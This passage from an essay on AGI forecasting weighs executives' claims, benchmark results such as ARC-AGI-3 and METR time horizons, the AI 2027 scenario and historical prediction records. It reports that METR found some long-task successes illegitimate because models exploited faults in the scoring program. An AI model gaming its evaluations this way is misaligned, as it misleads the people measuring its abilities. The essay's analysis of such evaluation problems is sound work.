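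### Replies to the comparison

Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, concludes that because warnings about AI resemble old prophecies of the end of the world, they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This does not follow, because a warning may be true even if people accept it out of anxiety.

A reader who largely agreed with Freddie deBoer's criticism of AI hype objected, in a comment on his essay, that it committed "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. An atheist can say that Christians believe because they fear death, and a Christian can say that atheists disbelieve because they want to sin without punishment, but neither argument shows whether God exists. A critic could dismiss AI sceptics in the same way, by suggesting that they find it comforting to think no machine will ever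 match them.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief itself is offered as evidence. If someone's only argument is that many clever people in San Francisco expect AGI soon, it is reasonable to ask why they expect it. If the reason is that they want to live forever, their agreement is weak evidence. That motive, like a company's financial interest, is no reason to reject the forecast, and it has no bearing on a forecast that rests on measurements. In his 2026 essay, Brooks observes that the thoughts behind technology hype resemble those that give rise to religions, but he says his argument doesn't depend on the resemblance.

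Religious language is also a convenient insult. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, jokes that "The AGI Coming is Nigh!", and the Lawfare reviewer refers to "magi" and "gurus". Lindsay's point that definitions of AGI vary widely is fair, but it would be just as strong without the joke. Weizenbaum used a political insult instead, remarking that Joseph Goebbels could have delivered Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning to intellectuals if "national socialism" replaced the computer. This comparison is weak because a defender of the printed book could also have delivered the warning with "books" substituted.

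When Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger answered, "I think that's completely backwards." In his view, sceptics need faith to keep denying the obvious. Krueger expects AGI in perhaps five years but admits that nobody knows for sure. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told MIT Technology Review that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is inevitable and close. They could both be partly right, since there is good evidence that AI has improved quickly but none that makes any particular date certain.

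Unlike prophets, many forecasters publish a probability or a range of dates, and change it when they learn something. The median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. A group that treated its date as sacred would not have moved it by 13 years. The change could still reflect excitement about ChatGPT more than careful thought.

### How to tell faith from forecasting

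A forecaster should be able to say what would show that the forecast is wrong, and should be willing to revise it in either direction.

Stating in advance how a prediction will be judged prevents excuses afterwards. Kurzweil did this in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. They agreed on detailed rules for the judges, so Kurzweil can lose the bet whatever he believes about machines being spiritual. The members of People Unlimited made no such commitment, and they could dismiss any death as evidence against their beliefs by saying it was the dead person's own fault.

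A forecaster who would raise her estimate after a success must also be willing to lower it after a failure. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI within five years at 40 per cent and thinks the next big model is equally likely to impress or disappoint her. If an impressive model would raise her estimate to 55 per cent, a disappointing one has to lower it to 25 per cent, because the two possible estimates must average 40. If she would stay at 40 after a disappointment, the average would be 47.5, and she should have started there. Someone who becomes more confident after every success but excuses every failure is therefore making a mistake, even if the excuses sound reasonable.

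By this standard, the enthusiasts who postponed their dates after GPT-5 were right to do so. One disappointing model was a reason to expect AGI later, though it could not show that AGI was impossible. They would deserve suspicion if they postponed the date by a year every year and remained just as confident. I. J. Good, who gave margins and revised his dates, also did well. He may also have reversed his view of the outcome. You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good* reports that he eventually changed "survival" to "extinction", but it is a weak source for such a striking change.

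Warnings of extinction are harder to test. Yudkowsky has put the chance that AGI will end in catastrophe as high as 99.5 per cent. Nobody would survive to confirm the forecast, and people may learn that it was wrong only after building the machine he wants them not to build. He can still make his view testable by using it to predict how weaker systems will behave, such as whether they will resist attempts to correct them, and by lowering his estimate if those predictions fail.

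Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Someone who says that machines only imitate intelligence should name a task that imitation could not do, and become less confident if a machine does it. Dreyfus named several such tasks in 1965, including the use of natural language, so we can say that he was wrong about them.

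## Recent claims of imminent AGI and how they have fared

Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have made many public forecasts about AGI, and several of the predicted dates have passed. In 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, though they and their rivals don't share a definition of it.

### What the speakers meant

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time linked this to OpenAI's usual test for AGI, which concerns "most economically valuable work". That statement gave no date for AGI, but in a Bloomberg interview published at about the same time, Altman said it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. Later that month, amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told fans to lower their expectations,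 according to Fortune (2025).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later Anthropic made a much firmer forecast, telling the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

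Elon Musk defined AGI in 2024 as AI smarter than the smartest human. He did not say at which tasks, which leaves the comparison unclear because no one person is the best at everything. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2024 that if AGI meant doing well on any test people could set, AI would get there within five years.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Due | Position in November 2026 |
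|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem like a generally well-educated person | August 2025 to August 2026 | Plausible |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, probably | January 2029 | Not yet due |
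| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, in the scenario *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI can do any coding task as well as the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | Not yet due |
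| Altman | June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights, probably | End of 2026 | Probably met |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet due |
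| Musk | January 2026 | AI may be smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due |

### Forecasts that have come due

Musk's forecast for 2025 is the clearest miss, and he more or less conceded it at Davos in January 2026, when he made the same prediction for the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. In less than two years he had pushed the date back by one to two years, so the predicted event was about as far away as when he made the first forecast.

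Amodei's 2023 forecast about conversation has done better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of Turing's imitation game in which interrogators talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5, which the experimenters had told to play a character, as the human 73 per cent of the time, far above the 30 per cent Turing expected by about 2000. The experiment supports Amodei's forecast but does not settle it, because an hour gives a questioner many more chances to find a weakness.

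Amodei's forecast about code is easier to check. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Shibu (2025) reported this in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* as a prediction that AI would write all code within a year, leaving out his "perhaps". Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he claimed that the 90 per cent forecast had come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, though not on every team.

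Anthropic later reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Merged code is code that has passed review and joined the main program. The latest date Amodei had given for 90 per cent was eight months earlier, so his prediction was premature even for his own company, which had good reason to use Claude heavily. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. A prediction in March 2025 that AI would write most of Anthropic's code within fifteen months would have been correct, though many people would have thought it just as extravagant.

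An AI can also write most of the code without doing most of the work. In August 2025, when the first deadline was near, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers. According to Shibu, they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. By the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

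The same evidence is relevant to Altman's forecast for 2025. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer instead of only answering questions, did enter ordinary use among programmers that year. It is much less clear whether they "materially changed" what companies produced. If Anthropic's engineers had to supervise most of what Claude did, workers elsewhere probably had to supervise more.

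Altman's forecast for 2026 looks better. In a June 2025 essay, he expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out new insights. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. A single new proof that mathematicians confirm would fulfill the forecast, because Altman did not say how important the insights had to be.

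In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded, and defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Needing help doesn't disqualify the system, since human interns also need it. But OpenAI chose the criteria, took the measurements and announced the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

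### Claims that AGI has arrived

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how far away AGI was, defining it as AI that could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*.

Huang's example fell well short of Fridman's definition. He said he would not be surprised if an AI agent created a digital influencer or a social app that became an instant success, though he added that many people use such things for a couple of months before they die away. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His example was hypothetical, and a briefly popular app is not a company that AI has grown and run, so he gave no evidence for his claim under the definition he had just accepted.

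Six months later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that the same post credited Nvidia's hardware, saying OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. Huang's two claims conflict unless he had changed what he meant by AGI, because AGI that existed in March could not have arrived with a new model in September.

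Greg Brockman of OpenAI had earlier put AGI at "70 to 80%" of the way there, a figure nobody can check without knowing what the remaining 20 to 30% consists of. In September he said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test with these statements. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed.

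The results the society collected vary widely. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which involve operating a computer, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities. The society also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. A company may have impressive results from several systems without having one that can do everything. Days after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, while Astra had helped put it into a form a computer could check.

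Brockman may sincerely believe "we're there", but he has not shown that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. None of these scores shows whether it does, because nobody has tested it on a representative sample of the work people are paid to do.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public and kept a set that people can solve completely. It scores models partly on how many actions they need, since a program that tries everything can often win without understanding the game.

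Early in 2026 the best models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9 per cent with another.

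With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than giving it more time to reason. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at the highest.

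OpenAI had argued in July that the standard setup held its models back, because those two features alone had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The argument has some merit, since a person playing a game remembers the reasoning behind the last move, and a test that makes a model forget it may underestimate the model. ARC Prize replied that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that only a shared setup allows a fair comparison between companies.

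Many people compared the wrong figures. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only Astra had used the adapter. Without it, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement on Sol's score within a few months.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent when run with Strands' own software, compared with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent. The company was testing its own product, so the figure deserves caution. If it is accurate, much of the apparent difference in intelligence between models came from the software around them.

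Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. But with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The staff were surprised and acknowledged that their forecast had been too cautious.

### Why ARC Prize and Marcus do not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after Astra did well. The benchmark's games are short and have fixed rules, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Ordinary work often has none of these features. A manager cannot replay last month's negotiation and may not know for years whether it went well. Mike Knoop, a co-founder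 of ARC Prize, concluded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet lists ten tasks for AI to perform by the end of 2027, and the two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of working code from a non-programmer's description. Three others require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

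Hardly anyone could do those last three tasks, so failing them does not show that a system lacks ordinary human intelligence. But a system cannot pass eight of the ten without passing at least one of those three, so Marcus and Brundage's test requires more than most people can do, though no more than Amodei's definition of powerful AI does. Their list has the advantage of being fixed. Neither of them has lost yet, as the deadline is more than a year away.

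The AGI Society also lists older tests that involve physical or everyday work. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid to do. Nilsson's test comes closest to OpenAI's definition, but it is the slowest and most expensive to run.

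### Mathematics and the Epoch index

Epoch AI, a research institute, produces two other measurements that supporters of short timelines often cite. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

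The two figures come from different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected edition in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole. Fixing errors cannot account for most of such a large rise, but the errors show that even specialists struggle to write reliable tests at this level. FrontierMath also measures something narrower than mathematical research. Its questions are already chosen and known to have answers, whereas mathematicians spend much of their time deciding which questions are worth asking.

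The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises towards 100 per cent as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare models that have no benchmarks in common, provided that enough other models have scores on both sets of benchmarks.

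GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured since 2024. Progress has been fast, but among public models it has not clearly accelerated in 2026.

No score on the index is defined as AGI, and nobody knows what score would correspond to doing most jobs. A model that scores 167 is not a third more capable than one that scores 126. Because the index is built from benchmarks, it also omits whatever they don't test, such as work that takes months or depends on other people.

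### Time horizons

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to express progress in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

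The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, it was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extending METR's type of curve through these two points gives a horizon of about seven seconds at 99 per cent success. The data cannot support an exact figure that far out, but they show why a model with a horizon of several hours may be of little use to someone who needs it to be right nearly every time.

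METR first found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and found a much faster rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, gives a median estimate of three years to AGI, but forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and can no longer raise that share quickly.

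METR's longest time-horizon estimates are the least reliable, because it needs plenty of tasks near the length at which a model fails half the time, and it has few that take people more than a day or two. It treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. The estimate at 80 per cent success was about an hour and a half.

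METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of the recorded successes illegitimate. A model can, for example, exploit a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Counting these successes inflates the results for the longest tasks, which people quote when they argue that AGI is near.

### *AI 2027* and the pace of research at Anthropic

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, and machines far surpass people by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* presents this as a plausible course of events. Kokotajlo's own median date at the time was 2028, and some of his colleagues expected it to take longer.

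In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of their other predictions were roughly on schedule. The scenario allowed 23 months from publication to its superhuman coder in March 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace it would take 35 months, which moves the date to about March 2028. The authors had lengthened their timelines during 2025, but in an April 2026 update Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague brought their expected dates forward again, using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's time horizons.

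The scenario depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR published the best outside evidence so far in November 2026, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

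The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. He adds that the growth estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

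Anthropic's staff described a far greater effect. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a project that took 100 days would take just under 50 days, so it would go about twice as fast. But people also judge their own productivity badly. In May METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it had found it hard in its own research to get accurate answers to such questions.

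The assessment has two large gaps. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but without those details outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

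METR found that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which might seem a reason to exaggerate instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

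Some forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That seems to overstate the lead. In the scenario, AI has doubled the leading company's rate of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026 and tripled it in January 2027, so a doubling in October is at most slightly early. METR also measured benchmark scores rather than algorithmic progress, and attributed only part of the increase to AI.

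The assessment has already prompted new forecasts. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, meaning by November 2027. He quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Both men were extending a trend, which is reasonable as a first guess, but METR was told that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and a tool that makes researchers twice as fast may still be unable to replace them. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times as it received more information.

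### Compared with 1957

Simon's evidence in 1957 was a handful of separate programs, all far narrower than today's models. The Logic Theorist proved theorems and another program played draughts, but neither could do the other's task. Astra can write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games. It also does some of the work that people had to do for the General Problem Solver. When ARC Prize's testers gave Astra a new game, it invented a compact notation for the objects and moves. In a setup that let it run code, it also wrote its own search programs and planners.

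Generalizing from present results therefore takes less extrapolation than Simon's claim did, but it still takes some. Each game was designed with a goal that could be reached in a modest number of moves. Simon's example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has no such goal. A language model can now produce a good draft in seconds, but none of the benchmarks tests whether it can find out what the employees want, get the managers to agree, and notice a year later that the policy isn't working.

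Independent testing has improved just as much. Newell, Shaw and Simon chose the Logic Theorist's theorems and ran the experiments themselves, and it became clear how easy those theorems were only after Hao Wang wrote a rival program. ARC Prize keeps its main test games out of public view, and on the day of Astra's release it published both scores and explained the difference. But testers are not fully independent of AI companies. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and Anthropic decided which of METR's findings the public could read.

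Simon could point to almost no commercial use of AI beyond a program that designed electric motors for a manufacturer. Leading AI companies now have millions of paying customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at 8 times a year in 2026. People pay for these systems because they find them useful, so the progress cannot be only publicity. This revenue is much weaker evidence of generality, since Digital's R1 saved the company millions of dollars a year but could only configure computers.

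Failures were easier to detect in the old programs than in today's models. The Logic Theorist failed to prove 14 of the 52 theorems it was given, but every step in the proofs it did produce followed from the rules, and a failure was obvious because there was no proof. Today's models succeed at far harder tasks, but their wrong answers can look exactly like right ones. METR had to examine long runs individually to find that some apparent successes were not real. Users therefore have to check a model's work, and checking a task that would take an expert several days may also require an expert.

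## How much a record of failed forecasts should count

Today's forecasters have much better evidence than Simon had, but people have been predicting human-level AI within a few years or decades for seventy years. Every predicted date that has passed was wrong, unless one accepts the 2026 claims that human-level AI has been achieved. How much this should count against a new forecast depends on who made the old ones and on what a missed date is evidence of.

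### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

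Two experts' predicted dates for AGI were often fifty years apart. Even without the dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years, according to Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Because the forecasts are so spread out, most of them will be far off whenever AGI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range can make a forecaster's work seem important, and the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. But Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' share of these forecasts only weak evidence of a preference for such dates. Some of the clustering may come from the way people talk, since someone who says "in twenty years" may just mean "not soon, but eventually".

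AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, later removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years from the collection. It also added some missing forecasts, bringing the total to 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people expected similar waits before and after 2000, so the expected date moved later as time passed. The six forecasts from before 1980 were more hopeful, all giving waits below the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 per cent of the time.

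Another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, doesn't seem to be right, though people may still hope that AI will let them live longer. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death. The theory also implies that older forecasters would expect shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and expected wait (−0.017).

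### Were experts any better?

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014. Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. The published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for forecasts based on "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no argument and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

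Sorting people by what they actually did gives different results. The median dates below, from AI Impacts, cover forecasts made since 2000. The other columns come from a new analysis by Armstrong that Grace published with her correction.

| Group | Median date | Share expecting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
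| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts seem to differ, though the groups are small, with only six futurists and six others since 2000. People probably choose to work on AGI partly because they think it is achievable, so their earlier dates don't necessarily reflect better knowledge.

Even with correct labels, the collection could not have shown which group was more accurate. By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had failed and the rest were not yet due. None could have succeeded, because AGI had not arrived, so the 15 failures are mostly one fact counted 15 times. Forecasts that AGI would *not* arrive by 1990 or 2000 would all have been right for the same reason.

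There are better reasons to doubt experts on AGI than the faulty comparison. Armstrong and colleagues cite psychological research showing that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster can check each day's forecast the next day. Someone who forecasts AGI may wait decades for an answer and has no earlier case to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop should have been far more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in AI, but Dreyfus's predictions about the following years were more accurate.

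### Who was in the sample

Muehlhauser objects that these forecasts come from a few social circles, chiefly one group of futurists and the people in one series of interviews. The people who searched for forecasts worked for MIRI, which had created the website that published most of the interviews. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had also been active on a mailing list where the futurists met. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts, and he came across several suitable ones that the collection had missed.

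He lists 5 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by the futurists, 23 from the interviews and 29 others, which makes 75, but he gives the total as 65. The number of others was probably 19, because he also says that the three named categories make up about 70 per cent of the forecasts. Their 46 forecasts are 71 per cent of 65 but only 61 per cent of 75.

The correction slightly strengthens his objection, because it leaves fewer forecasts from outside the three categories. The interviewees were varied, including a prize-winning mathematician and a historian, but they answered much the same questions within about a year. That makes the interviews more like one survey than 23 separate forecasts. The pattern of dates 15 to 25 years ahead may therefore be due more to whom MIRI's searchers could easily find than to a tendency among forecasters in general.

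### Errors in the other direction

People who volunteer a forecast tend to have something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared the public forecasts in its collection with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave medians around a decade later, and the rest roughly agreed with the public forecasts. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this kind of selection could make experts' forecasts too early by decades. The 1972 survey was also less hopeful than the famous early statements, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes.

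The evidence on recent short-range forecasts is also mixed. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* checked forecasts about 2025 made since 2023 and found that most expected too much of AI. Its author warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

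Both findings can be true, because they concern different people and different questions. But they mean that nobody can correct a forecast just by adding years to it. A correction that suits Musk's dates would make the institute's median expert even less accurate about benchmarks. Underestimating benchmark scores also doesn't prove that someone's date for AGI is too late, since scores can rise faster than a system's usefulness in ordinary work.

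In surveys, AI researchers have moved their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence to earlier dates. The median dropped from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and a later AI Impacts survey put it at 2042. If the newest date is the best estimate, the earlier medians were 5 and 18 years too late. But the newer forecasts could be less accurate than the older ones, and nobody can check any of them yet. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same event can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

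Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved both earlier and later. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait on the site fell from 50 years to five as of 2025, even where the criteria included robotics. That implied AGI around 2030, but by early 2026 the site's median was about 2033, a wait of about seven years. In July 2026 the date shown in the site's list of questions was October 2032.

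### Laplace's rule and the starting date

Whatever anyone predicted, researchers have worked on AI for seventy years without building AGI, which is some evidence that AGI is hard to build. Laplace's rule of succession converts this record into an estimated probability of success.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know about it is that it has risen every day so far. Tom Davidson applied the same reasoning to AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. This assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before research began. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one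 imaginary failure.

The chance of failure next year is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. To find the chance that m years in a row all fail, one multiplies these fractions, and most of the terms cancel:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of success within m years is 1 minus this, or m/(n + m + 1). The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

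| Start of the count | Years without AGI (n) | Chance within ten more years | Wait for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
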